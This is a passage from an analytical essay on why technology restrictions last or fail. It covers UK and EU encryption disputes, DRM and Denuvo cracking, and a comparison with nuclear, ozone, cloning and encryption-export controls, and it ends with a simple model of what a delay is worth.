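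The judges have not yet decided whether the order is lawful, and its text is still secret. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). On 21 November 2026, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on.

The British government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online data should be no different. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the notice simply requires Apple to keep helping the police as it had for years. The usual technical objection is that Apple can give investigators access only by holding keys that a hacker or another government could also obtain. British users with something to hide can encrypt their files with another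 program before uploading them, so the notice mainly affects people who rely on Apple's settings.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so the service would have to search on the user's own device before encrypting the message. Security researchers call this client-side scanning.

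Member states and the European Parliament have argued over it since. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted messages, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes. A temporary regulation adopted in July lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 and excludes encrypted ones. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently do so.

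The negotiators still disagree about the permanent rules. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects and with a judge's approval, while the Commission and the member states want to keep general voluntary scanning. At least nine countries want companies to be free to look for new abuse images and for adults grooming children, as well as for images already in police databases. Supporters of these broader searches point out that looking only for known images misses abuse that is happening now.

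Encryption may be in dispute again. In a document leaked on 1 December 2026, Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, proposes deleting the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*), though companies would still choose whether to scan. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but it is far from certain that they will. If they don't, the temporary regulation and its exclusion of encrypted messages will stay in force until April 2028.

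## Why does copy protection fail as a barrier yet remain in use?

Encryption works well when the sender and the recipient both want to keep a message from outsiders. Digital rights management (DRM) uses the same mathematics, but the seller distrusts the recipient. A studio encrypts the film on a disc, and the customer's player has to decrypt it to show it, so the customer has both the encrypted film and the key. A manufacturer can hide the key in a chip or in deliberately complicated software, but it cannot withhold the key without also locking out paying customers. Even if the key were perfectly hidden, anyone could still record the picture and sound as the film plays.

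Copy protection fails as a barrier because one person can unlock a film and share it with everyone, so nobody else has to break the lock.

### The darknet argument

Biddle, England and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, built this weakness into a general argument in 2002, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. By "darknet" they meant every means by which people share copies, from cassettes passed between friends to file-sharing networks. (Today the word usually refers to hidden websites.) Their argument has three premises:

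1. Some users will get hold of any widely sold work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The first premise holds even if ordinary customers have no skill, because it takes only one expert to break the protection, or one insider to leak the work before it is protected. If the other two premises also hold, that copy will reach everyone who wants it.

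A sharing network also needs five things to run well, and the engineers used them to classify what copyright owners were doing about it.

| What the network needs | How owners attacked it |
|---|---|
| A way to bring in new works | DRM |
| Connections that carry copies | Legal pressure on internet providers, universities and employers |
| Devices that play the copies | Proposals to make every device check for a hidden mark |
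| A way to search | Lawsuits, such as the one against Napster |
| Storage | Lawsuits against people who shared large collections |

Lawsuits had worked best against the search function of file-sharing services. Napster, the first popular service, kept a central index of its users' songs and shrank after a court ordered it to police that index. Later networks had no central index. The engineers expected that if the law shut those down too, people would go back to sharing among friends, now with much faster connections and larger disks.

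Their conclusion about DRM depends on how quickly copies spread. If a copy reached every interested person instantly, even excellent protection would be useless after the first leak. Even weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would have to break it separately. Real networks fall between these extremes, so protection that will eventually fail can still be useful if it delays the first leak or if copies spread slowly.

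The first premise is the easiest to challenge. Microsoft's own Xbox One console went on sale in 2013, and for more than a decade nobody released a way to play copied games on it. Microsoft controlled the hardware and the software and could update both, which no film studio can do with other firms' players. But publishers sold most of the same games for personal computers, where pirates could get them. The premise therefore still holds for a work if any version of it is easy to unlock.

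### DVDs and Blu-ray discs

DVDs reached shops in the late 1990s with a scrambling system that used 40-bit keys, the length that American export rules then favoured. In October 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a short program that removed the scrambling from any disc. The industry could not change the system without making millions of existing players useless. Biddle and colleagues call such a design vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" attacks. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts.

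The DVD still exceeded all the industry's commercial expectations, and American sales kept growing into the mid-2000s. In 1999 a film was too big for most people to download, and renting one cost a few dollars. The lock had failed completely, but the third premise did not yet hold for films, so the failure cost the studios little at first.

The designers of Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2006, prepared for its copy protection to be broken. They gave player manufacturers separate keys, so that if one leaked, new discs could be made to reject it. Hackers were unlocking discs within a year. Since then the industry has periodically cancelled leaked keys, and the makers of copying programs have found new ones. Cancelling a key protects films that have not yet come out, but not those that someone has already unlocked.

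### The law behind the locks

Copyright owners had asked governments to protect these locks by law before most of them existed. In December 1996 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, adopted a copyright treaty whose members must provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who bypass technical protection. The treaty left the details to each government.

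The American version is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It bans bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or supplying tools to do so. For locks that control copying but not access, it bans only the tools. Breaking the law deliberately for profit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

The law has permanent exceptions for purposes such as security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions, which lapse unless renewed. The 2024 round allowed people to bypass locks to repair cars and commercial kitchen machines, among other things. The temporary exemptions cover bypassing a lock but not supplying the tools to do it, so a farmer may be allowed to unlock a tractor even though nobody is allowed to sell the farmer a program that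 does it.

Courts have mostly dealt with people who made or supplied tools. In 2003, Norwegian courts twice acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager who helped write DeCSS, because he had been entitled to open discs he had bought. Film studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the American hacker magazine *2600*, for posting the program, and won. The appeals court agreed in 2001 that code is speech, as Bernstein had argued about encryption, but upheld the ban because it targeted what the code did.

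Also in 2001, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted his employer, ElcomSoft, the next year. In 2022, however, an American judge sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for helping to sell devices for playing pirated Nintendo games.

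People who unlock their own discs at home have faced almost no legal risk. The record industry sued thousands of ordinary people, but for sharing music, which copyright law had forbidden long before 1998. An individual who breaks a lock or downloads an unlocked file is therefore very unlikely to suffer a serious penalty, and copying has stayed common.

### What happened when record companies dropped DRM?

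Record companies had sold most CDs without locks since the 1980s, and any computer could copy one. They still insisted on DRM for downloads when Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003. A customer who paid for a song got a file that worked only with Apple's devices and software, while a pirated copy played on anything. Biddle and colleagues had already warned that a seller competing with unlocked pirated copies would probably earn more without the lock.

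In April 2007 EMI became the first of the four major record companies to remove DRM from everything it sold online. Sony, Universal and Warner did not finish doing so until April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two-year gap to measure the effect on sales. She collected monthly American sales for 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before EMI's decision, and estimated in essence:

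log(online sales + 1) = β × (EMI album after April 2007) + album effect + month effect

The album effect controls for whatever makes one album always sell better than another, and the month effect controls for whatever changes for all albums at once, such as the growth of online shopping. β is the extra change in EMI's sales after it dropped DRM, and e^β − 1 turns it into a percentage. EMI's albums sold about 22% more online than the other companies' albums before the change and about 32% more afterwards, so Zhang puts the effect at roughly 10%.

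The gain came almost entirely from obscure records. In the version published in *Management Science*, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* gives a 40% increase for lower-selling albums and no benefit for top sellers. Zhang attributes this to people discovering unfamiliar music when friends pass it on. To test this, she looked at artists who had recorded for both EMI and another company. Their less popular albums at the other company also sold better, which greater convenience cannot explain because those albums were still locked.

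The 10% is less impressive than it sounds. It is an average that counts an obscure album as much as a hit, although albums that sold over a million copies accounted for more than 69% of all sales. For those albums, the working paper's estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter. Zhang estimated EMI's extra revenue at a little over $8 million. Apple also began selling EMI's unlocked songs in better sound quality, so some buyers may have been paying for that. But the other companies started selling some unlocked music through Amazon in late 2007, which would make the measured effect too small.

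Removing DRM seems not to have done the harm that the other record companies had feared. Warner's chairman publicly argued against EMI's decision to remove it, but within two years his company had done the same.

### What does an early crack cost a game?

Games give nearly the opposite result. Many publishers of PC games buy protection from Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. Denuvo told Kotaku Australia that its product is anti-tamper software, not DRM. A shop such as Steam checks that the player has bought the game, and Denuvo's code is meant to stop anyone from removing that check. To "crack" a game is to remove or defeat the protection.

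William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, as heise online's *Games* describes. Price and user ratings did not predict which games crackers would break quickly. He therefore treated the date of a crack as close to random and compared games that were cracked early with similar games that were still protected. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates of the cost:

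| When the protection falls | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% |
| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

A game that would earn $100 million uncracked would lose about $20 million if cracked in its first week and $5 million if cracked in its sixth. Protection is therefore worth about $15 million over the first six weeks and $5 million after that, because most people willing to pay full price buy a game soon after it comes out. Volckmann concluded that there is little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, particularly since many players dislike it.

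Volckmann based these figures on sales he estimated from user reviews and player counts, because Steam does not publish sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Crackers may also target the games that attract the most excitement, which he could not fully measure. If they do, the cracked games would otherwise have sold unusually well, and the true loss would be larger than he found. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study compares working protection with broken protection. It does not show what a publisher would have earned by selling an unlocked game from the start, without paying a licence fee or annoying customers.

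The first premise of the darknet argument most likely explains why copy protection preserved revenue for games while removing it did no visible damage for music. Everything EMI sold was already available unlocked on CDs and file-sharing networks, so DRM on its downloads kept nothing from pirates. No unlocked copy of a new Denuvo game exists until somebody makes one. The products also differed in age. The albums in Zhang's study were all at least several months old when EMI removed DRM, and some were from the 1970s, while the losses in Volckmann's study fall almost entirely on games in their first weeks.

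Publishers act as if they agree with Volckmann. Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix have used Denuvo around a game's launch and removed it some months later, according to TechSpot. Nearly all of these locks fail to keep games from being copied, but publishers pay for them to delay copying, so a lock that lasts a few weeks is a success for them. American officials also hoped for delay when they limited encryption exports.

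### Control over devices and competitors

The scrambling system on DVDs has been useless against copying since 1999, so delay cannot explain why it is still used. The system also gives control over DVD players, because a company needs a licence for it to make a player legally, and the licence comes with conditions. For example, players must respect region codes, which let studios release a film at different times and prices in different parts of the world. In 2009, after pirates had been copying DVDs without a licence for ten years, an American judge stopped RealNetworks, a software company, from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer, even though the copies it made were themselves locked.

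Google has similar power through Widevine, which most streaming services use to protect video in web browsers. In 2019 Google declined to license it to Samuel Maddock, who was building an open-source browser. Without Widevine, people could not have used his browser to watch the major services.

Firms have tried to use section 1201 to protect more than creative works. Lexmark, a printer maker, put a small program in its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject other brands, and sued Static Control, which made a chip that bypassed the check. An appeals court ruled against Lexmark in 2004. American courts have generally refused to let companies use the law where no copying of a creative work is at stake, but makers of cars, tractors and kitchen machines have relied on it enough that repairers have needed exemptions.

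This kind of control can also hurt the owners of the content. The record companies had demanded DRM to protect their music, but Apple's version tied their customers to Apple, which came to control more than 80% of online music sales. Sony, Universal and Warner first sold unlocked music through Amazon, probably because they wanted a strong competitor to Apple. Another shop's files would play on an iPod only if they were unlocked.

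### Did streaming solve the problem?

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with piracy on convenience and price. Music streaming follows that advice closely, since one subscription covers nearly all recorded music and is less trouble than searching for files. According to the industry's own figures, American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009. Piracy was only one cause of the fall, since online shops also let people buy one song instead of a whole album. By 2024 revenue had recovered to about $17.7 billion, most of it from streaming, but after inflation that is still about a third less than in 1999.

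Streaming services still use DRM. Spotify encrypts its music because otherwise a subscriber could download thousands of albums in a month and cancel. The encryption did not stop Anna's Archive, a pirate library, which announced in December 2025 that it had copied about 86 million music files from Spotify. But few subscribers want to manage a collection of that size when they can rent a better-organised one for the price of an album a month. Streaming made piracy less attractive by improving the legal alternative.

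Streaming has been less successful against video piracy. MUSO, which tracks piracy, counted about 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024, with television the largest category. MUSO sells anti-piracy services, and a visit is not the same as a lost sale, but the upward trend is clear enough. The usual explanation is that films and series are divided among many services, so a household may need four or five subscriptions to watch what it wants, while a pirate site has everything in one place. Streaming reduced piracy much more where a single legal service also had everything in one place.

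The protection on the video itself is in much the same state as Blu-ray's. Services send their best picture quality only to devices whose hardware guards the keys, so some paying customers get a poorer picture because their computer isn't approved. Good copies of new series still tend to appear on pirate sites within hours of release, so the protection doesn't delay piracy for even the few weeks that game publishers get.

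### Denuvo in 2026

Those few weeks are now at risk too. For years, hardly anyone could break Denuvo. In 2018 a Bulgarian known as Voksi was doing much or most of the cracking, according to Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018). That summer Irdeto said that Bulgarian police had arrested him after its own investigation, though Voksi claimed he had gone to them voluntarily, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo investigation reportedly leads to arrest for games pirate Voksi* recounts. When so few people can crack Denuvo, one arrest or retirement can protect every new game that uses it for months.

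At the end of 2025 pirates found a general bypass that tricks Denuvo's checks without removing them. It requires players to turn off some of Windows' security features, and many are unwilling to do that for software written by a hacker, so they wait for a proper crack. Most of those have come from one anonymous cracker, voices38. Over about 24 hours on 5 and 6 September 2026, voices38 released cracks for five games and a second cracker released one for Far Cry 5, Notebookcheck reported.

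Most of the six were years old, so by Volckmann's estimates their publishers lost almost nothing. Newer games are the greater worry. Capcom's Pragmata was cracked about a month after release, and a LEGO Batman game almost as soon as it reached Steam, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). If that became normal, publishers would be paying for protection that no longer delayed cracks.

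The copy protection on 007 First Light lasted two months. The game's developer, IO Interactive, added Denuvo a few days before release and had removed it by late July, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026). IO has not explained why. The game was probably cracked before the removal, since it is on Denuvo's list of games that voices38 cracked and there would have been little point in cracking it afterward.

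Denuvo sued voices38 in California on 14 September under the anti-circumvention rules, naming 26 games. It wants damages and an order that would also cover future games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Wilson notes in *Denuvo is suing someone for cracking their DRM* that such lawsuits are rare. Voices38 replied on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal."

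Denuvo first had to identify the cracker it was suing, and the court allowed only nine of its 46 requests for data, as Frank (2026) reports in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*. Reddit refused to hand over anything. Valve, which runs Steam, and the chat service Discord had no information that identified the cracker, who had deleted one Steam account on the day the court approved the requests. On 26 November Denuvo asked for an extension until 15 March to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *Denuvo versus voices38*.

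DenuvOwO, another group that had been cracking Denuvo games, announced that it was stopping after Denuvo asked the court for help in identifying voices38, as Sobiraj (2026) describes in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. Legal threats can evidently deter some of the few people with the skill to break this protection. But players need only one cracker who keeps going, and voices38 has continued to release cracked games.

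## Which conditions separate the five cases?

One anonymous programmer can defeat a game's copy protection for everybody, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty still restrains nearly all other countries even though four have built nuclear weapons since it took effect. The table below scores the five cases around the year in brackets, using the same cut-offs. For encryption that year is 1992, when the US government agreed to the 40-bit rule for mass-market software, because the older munitions controls applied to a very different market. High verifiability, a strong chokepoint, high enforcement, few capable actors and a low value of defecting should all help a restriction last.

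| | Fissile material (1970) | Ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | Cloning people (1998) | Encryption exports (1992) | DRM (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Middling | Middling | Low | Middling | Low |
| Number of capable actors | Low | Middling | Low | High | High |
| Physical chokepoint | High | Low | Middling | Low | Low |
| Enforcement | Middling | Middling | Unknown | Low | Low |
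| Value of defecting | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| Is the rule still in force? | Yes | Yes, and stricter | Yes, in dozens of countries | Mostly repealed in 2000 | Yes |
| Is behaviour restrained? | Mostly | Almost completely | No known breach | Not since 2000 | No |
| Has it achieved its purpose? | Largely | On course | As far as anyone knows | Partly, until 2000 | Only as a delay and as control over devices |

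Many of these scores are open to dispute:

- Outsiders would probably have noticed a new reactor or gas-diffusion plant in 1970, but Iraq later hid a smaller enrichment programme for years, so verifiability for fissile material is middling.
- The UN imposed sanctions on Iran four years after an exile group exposed its enrichment work, but took more than a decade to do the same to North Korea, which makes nuclear enforcement middling.
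- Air measurements reveal a large breach of the ozone treaty, though often not the country responsible.
- A couple of dozen firms made nearly all the world's CFCs in 1987, but the chemistry is simple enough that a few hundred others could probably have learned it within five years.
- Courts jailed some people who broke the ozone rules, while the treaty's members gave Russia more time and money.
- A laboratory can buy cloning equipment on the open market, but it would struggle to find dozens of human eggs and ten or more surrogate mothers.
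- A large cloning attempt would be hard to keep quiet, but a single cloned child would not be.
- American officials could see what software companies sold abroad, but not what a programmer emailed.
- Prosecutors dropped the best-known encryption case, so enforcement there is low, even though the big companies obeyed.
- Most customers in 1992 had not asked for strong encryption, so the value of defecting was low at first.
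- In 1998 people could not legally download most music or films at any price, which made the value of copying them high.

### Is any condition necessary or sufficient?

A condition is necessary if no restriction lasts without it, and sufficient if every restriction that meets it lasts. One counterexample is enough to reject either claim, provided the case is scored correctly.

A restriction can last without being verifiable if few people want what it forbids. A cloned child would be almost impossible to spot, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person, probably because few people wanted to and almost nobody could. None of the five cases shows that a restriction on something widely wanted can last without inspectors. Verifiability also isn't enough to make a restriction last, since inspectors caught North Korea before it had a usable arsenal and it built one anyway.

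The number of capable actors separates the cases where behaviour is still restrained from those where it isn't. Encryption and DRM are the only two cases with more than a thousand capable actors, and the only two where behaviour is no longer restrained. The National Research Council estimated in 1996 that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download strong encryption from the internet. Enforcement nearly separates the cases too, since it is low only in encryption and DRM, but cloning has no enforcement score.

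The number of capable actors matters most when the forbidden thing can be copied. Suppose each capable actor has a 1% chance of breaking a restriction in any year, independently of the others. With 20 actors, the chance that nobody breaks it that year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 1,000 actors, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the first violator can give the result to everyone, as with a cracked game, the restriction fails almost at once. If each violator has to do all the work again, as with an illegal CFC factory, only about 1% of actors break the restriction in an average year, whether there are 20 or 1,000.

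Both cases with high numbers involve software or files, which are easy to copy, and the other three involve physical things. These five cases therefore cannot show whether large numbers or easy copying weakened the restrictions.

A restriction can last without a physical chokepoint, as the ozone treaty has. Only fissile material has a strong chokepoint, and it made nuclear weapons programs slow and expensive for India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. All four still built weapons, so a chokepoint isn't enough to stop a determined state.

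DRM shows that a strong law is not enough, since copying is still common despite the prison terms in American law. Encryption is the better test of real enforcement, because the big software companies mostly obeyed the export controls and then helped persuade the government to repeal them.

The enforcement score is also flawed because it counts only what happened to violators, so a system that deters nearly everyone can score poorly. If nuclear sanctions deter as well as Miller argues, the few states that suffered them were the ones least afraid of them.

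A low value of defecting isn't necessary either. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 17 countries that launched a nuclear weapons programme, of which ten acquired deliverable weapons and seven did not. The launches are good evidence that defecting had a high value for some states. Penalties, alliances and the difficulty of the work offset that value, though alliances did so partly by making a bomb less useful.

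Some of these offsets come from what a restriction permits. Civilian nuclear power gives a country skills that would help it build a bomb. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme more likely to be detected and sanctions more costly, because a country with power reactors has more to lose. Permitting reactors therefore makes the restriction on weapons easier to verify and enforce.

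A value of defecting that stays low comes closest to being sufficient for a restriction to last, because people rarely break a rule to do something they don't want to do. The initial value is a poor guide. It was high for CFCs, where the restriction held, and low for encryption, where it collapsed, but within ten years it had fallen for CFCs and risen for encryption.

### How each case changed over time

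Following one case through time keeps more things constant than comparing uranium with films. The physics of a uranium bomb, for example, has not changed since 1945.

Kemp recounts that the wartime gas-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp put its cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

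In 1954 the State Department decided that Brazil's access to centrifuges was "contrary to U.S. interests", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, later reported that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. In 1960 the United States tried to make the technology secret again. By then, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), non-Americans had done the important work outside the United States, so the secrecy rules restricted American researchers while European ones continued more freely.

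At least twenty countries have since built or acquired centrifuges. Since 1970, the chokepoint has weakened, small plants have become easier to hide, and more states have gained the capability. The ban should have collapsed if it depended on a chokepoint, but the number of nuclear-armed states has risen only slowly, and Pakistan is the only one that relied on centrifuges for its first bombs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says most countries able to make centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, seem satisfied with having the option.

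In the same decades, American sanctions became close to automatic, exporters coordinated their rules and inspectors gained new powers. These changes may have replaced the chokepoint as it weakened, so its decline does not show that it was never needed. The early scarcity of enrichment plants gave governments about twenty years to set up the treaty, the inspections and the alliances that now do much to keep the restriction in place.

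Some accounts of the ozone treaty's success, including *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, list available substitutes for CFCs among the favourable starting conditions. If that is right, countries' gains from defecting were already falling in 1987, and the treaty's task was easy. To test this, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned each year the 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

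Mentions of the substitutes were few and steady until 1987. After the treaty they rose much faster than mentions of the comparison chemicals, by about 400% for patents and 500% for articles. A second method, which builds a weighted mix of comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier history, gave estimates of 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods gave positive estimates.

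Patents on the substitutes climbed gradually after the signing. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped immediately if firms had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable. She also found a similar rise in patents for substitutes that consumers never see in the products they buy, which suggests that public pressure was not the main cause.

The substitutes were available in the sense that chemists had known of the molecules on paper for decades, but firms still had to find out whether they were toxic and how to use them in existing equipment. Dugoua concludes that the modest cuts agreed in 1987 made this research worthwhile, the research made further cuts cheaper, and governments could then agree to a complete phase-out. This is encouraging for treaty designers, but it means that a score taken in 1987 could not have predicted the result.

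Encryption before personal computers looks like a different case. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes an almost entirely military market after 1945. A few companies made encryption machines, and governments were their best customers. The United States produced a little more than half of the world's output, and its companies lost little by not exporting machines that few foreigners wanted to buy. The machines were hardware, which officials can control in much the same way as weapons. The restriction was easy because there were few capable actors, the equipment was controllable, and defecting had little value. Diffie and Landau judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

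By the late 1990s all of those conditions had changed. The law had stayed much the same for decades, so it cannot explain the collapse. But because several conditions worsened at once, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

### How much can five cases prove?

Five conditions, each scored high or low, can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Adding the middling score raises the total to 243.

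With only five cases, a condition can easily match the outcomes by chance. If none of the conditions had any effect and each case's score on each condition were a coin toss, any single condition would have a one in 32 chance of sorting all five cases correctly. The chance that at least one of the five conditions would do so is 1 − (31/32)⁵, or about 15%. The fact that the number of capable actors sorts all five cases correctly is therefore only modest evidence that it affects whether restrictions last.

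The sociologist Stanley Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four assumptions researchers must make to infer causes by simply comparing a few cases: each cause always produces its effect, measurements contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. None of the four holds here. A condition that usually matters may fail to matter once, so even the counterexamples are less decisive than they look. The scores above are debatable, restrictions have several causes, and a large number of capable actors weakens a restriction far more when each of them can copy the result.

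Records of why people acted partly solve this problem. Evidence that American software firms lobbied for repeal, or that China joined the ozone treaty almost as soon as the Multilateral Fund existed, is more useful for identifying causes than a column of scores. Changes over time also help, but only where a few conditions changed and the others stayed the same.

The choice of cases causes a separate problem. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes re-examined three well-known studies based on cases picked for their outcomes. She reached different conclusions when she tested the same arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome. The five cases here include both successes and failures, which avoids the worst version of this mistake. But people discuss these restrictions because their outcomes are striking, so ordinary, half-obeyed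 rules are missing. Five hand-picked cases also can't show how often a restriction with a given set of scores lasts.

Chokepoints, few actors and verifiability also tend to occur together. If a technology needs an enormous plant, few can afford one and it is hard to hide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* links enforcement to these conditions too, arguing that nuclear rules were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Three or four of the conditions may therefore all result from how much specialised physical plant the forbidden activity needs.

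The CFC and cloning restrictions each meet only some of the conditions. CFCs have no chokepoint, but the gases can be detected in the air. Few actors are capable of cloning, but a breach would be hard to detect. Both restrictions have held, which suggests that a restriction can last without meeting all the conditions, although cloning is weak evidence because so few people have wanted to do it.

### Conditions the list leaves out

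The score for the value of defecting already takes substitutes into account, but not who controls their supply. Chemical firms could invent new refrigerants and profit from them, whereas the US government's alternative to strong encryption was key escrow, which hardly anyone wanted.

The table does not include payments. India had been planning to expand its CFC production before the ozone treaty's members promised to help pay for giving up CFCs, according to Inside Climate News. Payments also helped produce North Korea's plutonium freeze in 1994 and the 2015 deal with Iran. Both agreements broke down, and in Iran's case the paying side withdrew first. A payment helps only while the recipient believes it will continue. Promises from the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund are more believable than most, because poor countries hold half the seats on its executive committee.

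Exemptions bring in powerful parties that would otherwise fight a rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and it would hardly have existed without that exemption. The Montreal Protocol on ozone gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024) name flexibility, along with equity and accountability, as one of three principles behind that treaty's success.

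The encryption controls also had an effective exemption, for banks. When officials granted it, banks were the main customers for strong encryption, as the National Research Council noted, so it satisfied the group most likely to object. Online shopping then created millions of other customers, and the exemption no longer covered everyone who opposed the controls. Exemptions also leave gaps in a restriction. The nuclear treaty allows states to build enrichment plants, and leaks from exempted raw materials are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

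Stigma makes a forbidden thing less attractive even when nobody enforces the ban. Kemp told MIT News that the few dictators who built chemical weapons were universally shunned, which left few states interested in trying again. He suggested that governments build a similar norm against nuclear weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the biological weapons ban mattered despite the large Soviet violation, because scientists could not admit to working on such weapons, and that this probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs. But shame also gives violators a reason to hide, so a strong stigma may reduce violations and make the remaining ones harder to find. Home copying of films carries little stigma, which is another reason the law against it has so little effect.

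The last omitted condition is agreement among the most powerful states. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends on suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", meaning states that block sales. The United States and the Soviet Union were both thwarters during the Cold War, despite their rivalry. Gheorghe warns that the conditions that let states block competition among suppliers may be eroding. Russia's and China's votes against reporting Iran to the Security Council in 2026 fit that warning. A restriction whose enforcement depends on a few great powers can weaken even if the technology doesn't change.

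### How restrictions end

Barrett argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, because it has to deal with countries that stay out or leave as well as those that cheat. His distinction applies beyond climate. Repeal and technical change can also end a restriction.

| How it ends | Examples | Condition that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | American encryption controls, 2000 | Value of defecting to people with influence over the government |
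| Open exit | North Korea leaving the nuclear treaty, 2003; the United States leaving the Iran deal, 2018 | Enforcement |
| Hidden cheating | Iraq's enrichment programme in the 1980s; Chinese CFC-11 after 2012 | Verifiability |
| Technical change | Software replacing encryption machines; centrifuges replacing diffusion plants | Chokepoint and number of capable actors |

Better inspections help only against hidden cheating. North Korea left the nuclear treaty openly, and inspections could not have prevented that. The threat of a trade ban is better suited to open withdrawal, since a country cannot hide that it has left. Neither tool could deal with the United States leaving the Iran deal, because nobody could penalise it for doing so.

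Repeal often comes at the end of a long technical change, but officials could still have kept the encryption rules after 2000, as Congress has kept the ban on breaking DVD locks. The encryption rules cost large American companies sales, whereas the companies that own films want the DVD ban kept. A failed restriction can survive for decades if it benefits an organised group and the people it annoys are scattered.

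Some restrictions are much easier to restore than others after they fail. A country can rejoin a treaty, illegal CFC producers can stop, and a legislature can reinstate a repealed law. The failure of a restriction on knowledge is usually permanent, because nobody can withdraw a published program or, as the United States found in 1960, make engineers forget how a centrifuge works.

### What is a delay worth?

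Writers disagree about whether the encryption controls failed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says they did, because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software. Diffie and Landau credit the controls with forty years of success. Part of the disagreement is about dates, since the first judgement fits the 1990s and the second covers the whole period from the Second World War. The rest is about whether a restriction that eventually collapses can have been worthwhile.

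A simple sum shows what the answer depends on:

value of delay = T(h − r) + ahM − d

T is the number of years the restriction delays the spread of a technology, h is the harm the technology would do each year, and r is what the restriction costs each year. During the delay, people may prepare at a cost of d, which reduces later harm by a share a for M years.

Suppose a restriction delays a technology for five years, and the technology would do 10 units of harm a year. If people spend 20 units on preparation, they halve the harm for the following 20 years, which prevents 100 units of harm.

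| | Nobody prepares | People prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction costs 4 a year | 30 | 110 |
| Restriction costs 12 a year | −10 | 70 |

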